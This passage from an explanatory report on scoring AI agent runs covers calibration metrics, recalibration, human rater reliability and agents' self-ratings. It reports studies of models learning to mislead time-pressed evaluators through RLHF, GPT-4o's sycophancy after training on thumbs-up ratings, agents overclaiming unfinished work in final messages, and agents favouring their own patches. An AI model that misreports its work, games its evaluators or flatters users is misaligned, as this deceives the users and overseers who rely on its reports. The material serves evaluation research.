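ECE gives a misleading ranking here. The rater who gives every run the same score has a perfect ECE of 0, while A has 0.32. A developer who chose by ECE alone would therefore reject A in favour of a rater whose scores don't distinguish one run from another.

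AUROC can also mislead, because the scores may track something simpler than the quality of the work. Matsnev had GPT-5.1 give a confidence at each step of household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, and multiplied these into one score per run. AUROC was 0.90 to 0.96 across three ways of asking for the confidence. When he replaced the confidences with random numbers, it was still 0.92 to 0.94, and a score based only on the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99. The product falls as a run gets longer, and long runs presumably failed more often. A developer should therefore check whether run length alone predicts success as well as the scores do. The original scores also had an ECE of 0.33 to 0.44, so although they put the runs in nearly the right order, they were quite wrong as probabilities.

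### Small samples and round numbers

A's ECE of 0.32 depends partly on the choice of bins. With five bins it is 0.24, and with two it is 0.18. Inside a wide bin, scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low, so splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it. The agent's self-scores have an ECE of 0.56 whichever bins are used, because they are too high at every level.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds few runs, so its success rate varies by chance, and ECE counts that variation as error. If a perfectly calibrated rater scored 100 runs, ten in each of ten bins, the ECE would average about 0.10, although the true error is zero. With 10,000 runs spread evenly over the same bins, it would average about 0.01.

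*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured this bias on simulated data and found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of runs. Neither paper gives a number of bins that suits every project, so a developer should report the sample size and the bins along with the ECE, and preferably the Brier score too.

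A further difficulty is that language models use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 per cent of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4 per cent of questions and was right on 79 per cent of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85 per cent of the time when it did.

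These were single questions, but agents' scores for their own runs can also cluster. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict whether they would fix software problems. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself an average 99 per cent chance of success.

Bunching makes ECE sensitive to the choice of bins, because most bins are empty and moving one boundary slightly can shift a large block of answers into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on one set of questions, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The model's answers and confidences were the same in all three calculations. Bunching also limits discrimination, since a score can't rank two runs that both received 0.95.

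The habit seems to come partly from a preference for round numbers. Between 71 and 83 per cent of confidence scores were still multiples of five when Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73. Asking for a number may also encourage certainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80 per cent of cases that called for doubt when it had to choose a number, but in 14 per cent when it used words.

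In Dai and Wang's tests, confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than scores from 0 to 100 for all seven models compared. They did not test this scale on agent runs. Before calculating anything, a developer should count how often each score occurs. If there are only five or six values, each can have its own bin.

### Correcting scores after the fact

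If past outcomes show that runs with a score of 0.9 succeed only 40 per cent of the time, a developer can replace 0.9 with 0.4. Recalibration does this for the whole scale. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

The fitting program finds the values of a and b that make the known outcomes most probable. Many implementations replace the score with its log-odds, the logarithm of score / (1 − score). Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides the log-odds by a single number.

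Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It requires only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. For the ten runs it works like this:

1. Find the success rate at each self-score. It is 0 at 0.70, 0 at 0.80, 1/2 at 0.85, 1/3 at 0.90 and 1/2 at 0.95.
2. Look for a rate that falls as the score rises. The rate at 0.90 is lower than the rate at 0.85, so merge those two groups. Together they have two successes in five runs, a rate of 0.4.
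3. Use the resulting rates as the corrected scores: 0 for 0.70 and 0.80, 0.4 for 0.85 and 0.90, and 0.5 for 0.95.

On these runs the Brier score falls to 0.17. But the correction also gives a run with a self-score of 0.80 a zero chance of success, based on two failures. Isotonic regression can follow any rising pattern, including accidental ones, so it needs more data than Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers.

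Both methods need runs with known outcomes, some for fitting the correction and others for testing it. These runs are hard to collect because each requires a complete attempt and a trustworthy check. Zhang and colleagues compared calibration methods with only 100 to 400 runs. Their outcome labels came from a model judge and matched those of human experts on 90 to 95 per cent of a sample, so a score calibrated to them also reflects the judge's mistakes. For tasks without a verifier, people must label the runs, or the correction must be fitted on other tasks that have tests.

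Recalibration cannot give a score the ability to separate successful runs from failed ones. Runs 1 and 4 both had a self-score of 0.95, but one succeeded and the other failed, and any formula that uses only the score will give both the same recalibrated score. When a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the runs in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties, which change AUROC slightly (from 0.71 to 0.74 on the ten runs it was fitted to), but it never places a lower-scoring run above a higher-scoring one.

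Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review patches that the same model had written for 100 software tasks. Its estimates had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.01, but they don't mention testing the correction on separate runs, and 0.01 is suspiciously low for 100 tasks. Even if the correction held up, the AUROC would still be 0.58, so the scores would be well calibrated but little help in choosing between patches. They also told the reviewer to search for bugs. This lowered GPT's estimates by 0.12 on failed patches and 0.11 on working ones, nearly the same as subtracting a constant. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell further on failed patches than on working ones, which would improve discrimination, but neither difference was statistically significant.

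Better discrimination requires more information about the run. Zhang and colleagues first scored runs by the probabilities an agent's model had assigned to the tokens in its last step. On a set of hard science questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of this score from 0.424 to 0.139 but left AUROC at about 0.61. They also trained a small model on labelled runs, using up to 48 measurements of how token probabilities changed over the whole run. Its ECE was 0.102 and its AUROC was 0.71.

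### When a correction goes out of date

A correction records how scores matched outcomes for particular tasks and a particular agent. Suppose it turns 0.9 into 0.4 while the agent succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks, and the developer then switches to easier tasks with a success rate of 60 per cent. If successes and failures still receive the same mix of scores as before, the odds of success rise by the same factor at every score:

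(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.3 / 0.7) = 3.5

The old odds were 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The new odds are 2.33, or a probability of 0.70. The developer's 0.4 is now much too low, although the scoring method hasn't changed. To correct it, the developer has to estimate the new success rate, which requires a new batch of labelled outcomes. If the agent also begins to give its failures higher scores than before, this formula no longer works.

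*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested how well a calibration correction works on a different agent. The study used 4,989 coding runs by ten models. The scores came from a separately trained program that predicted each run's outcome partway through, not from the agents themselves. Cao fitted the predictor and its correction, Platt scaling, on runs from some of the models, then applied both to a model left out of the fitting.

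The correction usually transferred fairly well. For predictions of success, the average confidence across all ten models was only 0.02 too high, but for gpt-5-mini the gap was 0.19. The predictor was about 97 per cent confident on the runs it expected to succeed, and 78 per cent of them did. In a further set of tests, the median gap for this model was still 0.14 after Cao adjusted for its true success rate. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar lasting error of 0.11. A second benchmark did not confirm either gap, and this is one researcher's preprint, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. A developer who relied on the average and hadn't collected outcomes for those two models would have missed both errors.

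Training also changes the agent. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate calibrator for a language model's answers and applied it to versions of the model from other stages of training. ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.12, and AUROC between 0.87 and 0.89. The calibrator became less dependable on later versions of a model trained to reason about its own confidence, probably because that training had changed the model's internal workings more. A developer who uses corrected scores as a reward needs to collect new outcomes during training, because each update moves the agent further from the one whose runs were originally labelled.

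## One human evaluator as the only source of scores

When no test can establish whether an agent succeeded, people have to provide the labels. In many projects, one person provides them all, either the agent's developer or its user. The usual starting point for this kind of training is TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. A person watched an agent play a simple game such as Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. The agent learned to predict how that trainer would rate each move, and chose the move with the highest predicted rating. Reinforcement learning usually adds up predicted rewards over the rest of the game, but TAMER used only the predicted rating of the current move, because Knox and Stone assumed that a person who praises a move has already considered where it leads.

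That assumption is fair when the trainer can see everything the agent does. Someone who rates a modern agent's run may give one score for hundreds of actions without reading most of them, and the score reflects more than the quality of the work.

### What else one person's score contains

Suppose a developer scores forty runs in an evening. Without a second rater or outcomes to compare her scores with, she can't tell whether she is too lenient.

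Halo is the tendency for one good feature to lift the whole grade. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the others. An agent's closing message could easily have this effect, since a clear, confident summary may earn a high mark for correctness from an evaluator who has checked nothing else. Scoring correctness before reading that message would help.

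Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. If the developer gives a hopeless run 0.3 and a flawless one 0.8, their scores differ by only half as much as the scale allows.

Her standards may also drift. A run that would have got 0.6 at eight o'clock gets 0.5 at eleven, perhaps because she is tired, or because thirty other runs have changed her idea of what is normal. If she scores runs in the order in which the agent produced them during training, this drift looks like a decline in the agent. Shuffling the runs first keeps the two from being confused, and a gap between her average scores for the first ten and last ten runs then suggests drift.

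Even when the runs are shuffled, each score still depends on the runs just before it. A mediocre run can look better after three failures than after three successes. But shuffling spreads this effect evenly across all versions of the agent.

### Lessons from job ratings

Psychologists have measured how much a rating depends on the rater, mostly in workplaces, where a supervisor often gives an employee's performance a single score. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found that supervisors' overall ratings had an average reliability of 0.52. This is roughly the expected correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees, so nearly half of the variance in one supervisor's ratings is specific to that supervisor or is noise. *Corrections for criterion reliability in validity generalization*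 combined three meta-analyses, covering 66 samples and 18,582 people, and also reported 0.52. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a company would need to average the ratings of four such supervisors per employee to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Viswesvaran and colleagues found in every comparison they made that raters agreed with themselves more than with each other. If a lone evaluator re-scores some runs and gets similar numbers, this therefore shows that her standards are stable, but not that other evaluators would share them.

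Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to separate the sources of variance in two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager had seven raters, including two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. According to *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, only 21 to 25 per cent of the variance came from the manager being rated, while the raters' individual habits accounted for more than half. The rest came from the rater's position in the organisation and from random error.

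This result and the reliability of 0.52 measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, even though this one looks worse. Two bosses may agree partly because they both see an employee from a manager's position, and Scullen and colleagues counted that shared view separately from performance.

Researchers also disagree about whether all differences between raters are error. Lance (2008) argues that studies may have mistaken legitimate differences between the views of bosses, peers and subordinates for bias. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (2022), treating even a moderate share of rater variance as real information brought reliability noticeably closer to accepted standards.

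These numbers don't apply directly to agents, because a supervisor rates months of work, largely from memory, while an evaluator can open the log of a run. The trained annotators of phone agents described earlier agreed quite well, but they had instructions and answered a pass-or-fail question. Giving a whole run 0.7 on general impression is closer to what a supervisor does.

### One person, two answers

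Raters also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this in the kind of data developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a chatbot's replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

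Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, 36 per cent of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

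The same annotator sometimes gave very different scores to the same or reworded content. One saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a reactor's safety systems, then rated a reworded version 0.

PRISM had 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 the annotator had no real opinion to report. In 14, the annotator seemed to have made up an opinion on the spot. For example, the same person gave 87 and 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive. Four more looked like misreadings. These labels are the researchers' interpretation of the content and scores, so they are less certain than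 the score gaps.

Few data sets contain many exact repeats, so the study also used a measure that works on different requests about the same type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within one type of harm / average variance of random groups of that person's ratings

The random groups are the same size as the group for that type of harm. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates similar requests similarly. A ratio near 1 means the type of harm makes no difference to how much the ratings vary.

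Less consistent people also rated requests as less harmful. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only noise, the two halves would have given the same ratings on average.

The correlation doesn't explain why the difference goes in this direction. Part of the reason may be that the scale has a maximum. A careless answer to a request that deserves 95 can be far too low but only slightly too high, so if most of the requests are harmful, carelessness will lower the average. The ratio may also reflect how finely a rater distinguishes between requests. A rater who considers any mention of self-harm dangerous will give all such requests similar, high ratings, while one who distinguishes a plea for help from a request for instructions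 will have more varied ratings and a lower average, though she may be the better judge. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the more permissive ratings as less stable, but a discerning rater and an erratic one can have the same ratio.

They also report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The total of 28 is almost exactly 18.6 per cent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flips about 11 per cent of the labels. Even that would be a substantial effect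 from the choice of raters, and with only one rater there is no majority vote to moderate it.

A developer can't easily avoid inconsistent scoring by choosing the right person, since age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, but she can measure it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. For someone who scores 300 runs at five minutes each, the repeats add an hour or two at most.

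### What a person can check in a long run

A consistent evaluator can still miss what went wrong. Spending ten seconds on each action in a 200-action run takes more than half an hour, and ten seconds is rarely enough to understand a change to a program. So an evaluator is likely to read the final message, open the file the agent produced, try it once or twice, and look at a few steps that seem suspicious.

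This will catch a missing file or a program that crashes at once. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that appears only with unusual inputs, a misquoted source, or damage to a file that nobody thought to open. The evaluator can tell from the log whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run, but only by looking for them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong work when time is short. One of their tasks was close to a code fix, though they didn't use long agent runs. Ten students with Python experience each had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. The study used a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average, to determine whether the program was correct.

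In a pilot study, evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for a human evaluator. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

After training, people approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted, rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's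 programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes.

In a second experiment, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Training with a reward model built for this task raised their false-positive rate from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented quotations for its wrong answers.

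These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the results don't estimate how often a current agent would mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also found that the reading experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could hardly reward correct answers, though it could still reward arguments that sounded good.

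Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they used incomplete passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage explains much of the gain. Of the three training set-ups, they tested only the one with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, and they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found shortened problem descriptions in about a third of the programming tasks, but didn't rerun that training with full descriptions.

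The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The programming experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model trained against two easy tests can learn to pass the kind of tests people write without solving the problem. Even before the disputed training, capable people who had ten minutes and could run the program accepted about three in ten incorrect programs.

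### Thumbs-up as a reward in GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can go wrong in practice, and they distinguish paid annotators from users who rate their own conversations. A well-known case involving users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

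One of the update's several changes was an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

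Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

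The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on these. More ratings wouldn't have solved the problem, because averaging doesn't remove a preference for agreement that most users share. OpenAI's account is evidence that thumbs ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes, so we can't tell how much they contributed here.

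### When a rater can be wrong

A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up because she likes it is reporting her preference accurately, but whether her rating is an error depends on what the developer wanted her to judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a rater, each with its own standard of correctness.

| Role | What the rater does | What can overrule the rater | Suitable check |
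|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Answers as the designer would | The designer's own judgement | Comparison with examples the designer has labelled |
| Evidence | Reports on a fact | Better evidence | Agreement with other qualified raters; a test, if there is one |
| Authority | Helps decide what the system should do | Only the limits of the role | Whether the rater has the right to decide |

OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time, which suggests they wanted annotators to reproduce their judgements rather than give independent opinions.

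Ratings can also measure what a community prefers, such as whether most people find a joke offensive. Disagreement between raters is then part of the result, so a developer should keep the share of raters who gave each answer instead of treating the minority as wrong.

Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne argues that nobody acquires it just by being an annotator. A group might have some authority if it represents the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions, but a lone annotator rating a model that serves everyone has none.

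Coyne's argument concerns models for the public, and a user who rates her own assistant has a more direct claim to decide the score. Suppose she asks it to decline an invitation by email and gives the run 0.9 because she likes short emails. A friend finds the email curt and would have given it 0.4. The friend hasn't found an error, because the user decides how her own emails should sound. Averaging the two scores would push the assistant towards a style that neither of them asked for. In this case, low agreement between raters is no reason to distrust the user's score.

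She isn't the authority on whether the dentist appointment was moved. If the assistant said it was, but the dentist never received the request, her 0.9 is wrong on that point, even if she was satisfied when she gave it. Her scores can also be a poor guide to her own taste. If she gives the same email 0.9 on Monday and 0.4 on Thursday, the assistant can learn little from either score. People may also reward a reply that they wouldn't endorse a week later, a problem raised by the GPT-4o update.

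Judging a code fix depends less on taste. Suppose a program crashes whenever someone opens an empty file, and an agent writes a patch. Whether the crash still happens is a question of fact. A reviewer's opinion is evidence, but a test overrules it, even if ten reviewers agree. If she checks the patch against the project's style guide, she applies the judgement of the people who wrote it to a new case, and they can correct her. Whoever owns the program decides whether an empty file should produce a warning or a blank page. The reviewer may have the authority to make that decision, but she doesn't get it from knowing Python.

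Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For the code fix, a developer could ask whether the crash is gone, whether the patch follows the style guide, and whether the owner wants the new behaviour. A single score of 0.7 could come from a working fix in ugly code or an elegant fix that still crashes.

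## How accurately agents rate their own work

Having even one person rate runs takes time, so many projects let the agent rate its own run. Several research groups have collected these self-scores without using them as a reward, so errors in the scores show how well a model judges its own work when inflated scores are not rewarded.

### Estimates before and after a run

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and tests determined whether each attempt had worked. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the probability of success. It could read files and search the code but couldn't run anything, so it couldn't see the test results.

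The second agent saw only the task and the existing code before a run, and also saw the finished patch after it. One set of instructions was to judge whether the patch was correct, and another was to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model (actual success rate) | When it gave the estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the run | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
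| | After the run | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the run | 99% | 0.53 (not reported) |
| | After the run | 77% | 0.51 (not reported) |
| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the run | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After the run | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

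Every mean estimate was far above the actual success rate. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while 11 per cent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

Faulty tests that rejected working patches could explain part of the gap. But to explain all of GPT's overconfidence after the run, the tests would need to have wrongly rejected 38 of its 65 failed patches, which seems unlikely.

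Only one of the AUROC intervals is entirely above chance (0.5), and only barely. With 22 to 35 successes per model, the study is too small to distinguish a weak ability from none, but a strong ability is unlikely because no reported interval extends above 0.78.

For all three models, the estimates made before the run ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, even though the agent had less information beforehand. None of these differences is statistically significant. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the run, the agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success because it expected the exact setting name to be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

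Asking several models to predict the result before a run wouldn't have helped much. All three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

Overconfidence also appears outside software. Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step of a run with its success rate on simulated shopping, household and website tasks. Confidence was too high on all five benchmarks and with all three ways of asking for it, and the calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. He also suspects that self-assessment distracts agents from the task. Across five models, the average success rate fell from 28.6 per cent with the simplest confidence question to 27.0 per cent with the most elaborate, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

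### Doubt that carries no information

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Confidence fell for every model. GPT's average went from 67 to 47 per cent, Gemini's from 87 to 67, and Claude's from 58 to 17, which was below its actual success rate of 27 per cent.

Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a developer could not have used the drop to stop failing runs early. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 0.46 in successful runs and 0.38 in failed ones. Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the other two, but with only 22 successes, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way.

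The instructions may have caused some of the doubt, since they told the agent to look for signs of confusion in the run. An unfinished run also looks less convincing than a finished patch. When the agent judged Claude's completed patches, its average estimate was back up to 61 per cent.

The fall in confidence made GPT's estimates better calibrated by moving their average closer to the truth. At the three-quarter mark their calibration error was 0.19, the lowest for any of GPT's estimates before recalibration. But their AUROC was 0.53, which means their ranking of the runs was still close to random.

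### Whether searching for bugs adds information

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. Among failed patches, the share with an estimate of 0.7 or higher fell from 72 to 45 per cent. A review took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

Telling the reviewer to find bugs sometimes uncovered a real fault. One failed patch for the Open Library website was meant to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw that the patch added the identifier to a list of fields and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that a later function would still drop the field, and gave the patch a 25 per cent chance.

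But when most patches fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no faults. To tell whether the reviewer was finding faults or just being more pessimistic, Kaddour and colleagues calculated how much the new instructions lowered the estimate for each patch, then averaged the drops for working and failed patches separately. The two averages should be about the same if the instructions only make the reviewer more pessimistic, but estimates should drop further on failed patches if it finds real faults.

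| Model | Mean drop on working patches | Mean drop on failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Recalibration would therefore give GPT the same improvement with less compute. The pattern for Gemini and Claude suggests that the search found real faults, and their AUROC also rose. The study doesn't establish why the models differ. Perhaps GPT raised as many objections to good patches as to bad ones, while the other two found more faults that mattered. The difference could also be chance, because each comparison includes at most 35 working patches.

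Another way to lower the estimates is to take the smaller of the two made before and after the run. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. AUROC hardly changed, so this method too mostly lowered the scores without improving the ranking.

### Confidence after using tools

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three conditions: answering from memory, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning had taught it to use one. The tool was a search engine for general-knowledge questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They then looked only at the questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

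With search, the model became more confident in its wrong answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, its average confidence was 0.86 when it answered from memory, 0.91 with instructions and 0.97 after training. With the interpreter, its confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and then 0.87 on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The other three sets of questions showed the same pattern.

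Xuan and colleagues suggest this happens because a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the model treats searching as verification. A code interpreter at least reports an error when a program crashes.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each tool was tested with only one kind of question, so the subject may matter as much as the tool. The model also seems to have struggled with the interpreter before training, since its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 12.2 to 4.4 per cent, and this may explain its lower confidence. Even the lowest average confidence in wrong answers was about 0.86, so the interpreter reduced the overconfidence but didn't come close to removing it.

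As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained models with a reward based on both the answer and the stated confidence. High confidence increased the reward for a right answer and reduced it for a wrong one, but any right answer received a higher reward than any wrong one. On one set of general-knowledge questions, this cut the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.30, raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70 and slightly improved its accuracy. A reward based on the Brier score cut the error to 0.09, but accuracy fell by about half. On the 2024 AIME problems, the error was still 0.57 after training with the first reward. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, so larger agents may respond differently.

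### Claims that the work is done

Agents rarely estimate their probability of success unless asked. They usually end a run with a message describing what they did, and a user may rely on that message instead of a score. Two further studies compare such messages with the actual work.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight proprietary frontier models in their own command-line tools and four open-weight models in a shared one. The agents had to review a set of files. The study counted a final message as an overclaim if it reported work that was missing from the log, such as reading a file the agent never opened. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or the quality of the review.

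Agents left some files unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final message either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55 per cent of all runs ended with a misleading message. The share of incomplete runs with misleading messages ranged from 59 to 96 per cent across models. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files read, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews had misleading messages.

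Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted coding agents' false claims by type. Of those it classified, 235, or 69.3 per cent, overstated the success of the task. In 110 of these, the agent claimed that unfinished work was complete, and in 71 it said the code would behave a certain way under a condition the code didn't handle. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often agents make them.

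In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code to a branch and reported "Done". But the user's pull request tracked a different branch, in another copy of the project, so it never received the changes. The tests didn't check whether the changes had reached the right branch.

Both studies show that false reports are still common among frontier agents. Agents in these studies weren't asked to estimate their probability of success, so the results don't show whether the gap between predicted and actual success has narrowed since Kaddour and colleagues ran their tests.

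### Self-preference

The agents that rated these software patches were judging work by their own model, so they may have favoured it. Self-preference means scoring one's own output higher than equally good output from others. It has to be separated from overconfidence and from high marks that the work deserves:

self-preference = (score for own work − its true quality) − (score for others' work − its true quality)

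The first bracket measures the judge's overconfidence about its own work. Subtracting the second bracket removes general leniency, which affects all work equally. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's patches succeed and 20 per cent of a rival's do. The table shows three invented judges, each rating its own patches and the rival's.

| Judge | Mean score for own patches | Mean score for rival's patches | Interpretation |
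|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | Overconfident by 0.50 about both; no self-preference |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.20 | Accurate about both; the higher mark is deserved |
| R | 0.50 | 0.10 | Self-preference of 0.20 |

Kaddour and colleagues checked for self-preference with a sample of 25. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74 per cent and Gemini's patches 51 per cent, a statistically significant difference of 23 points. Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91 per cent compared with 72 per cent.

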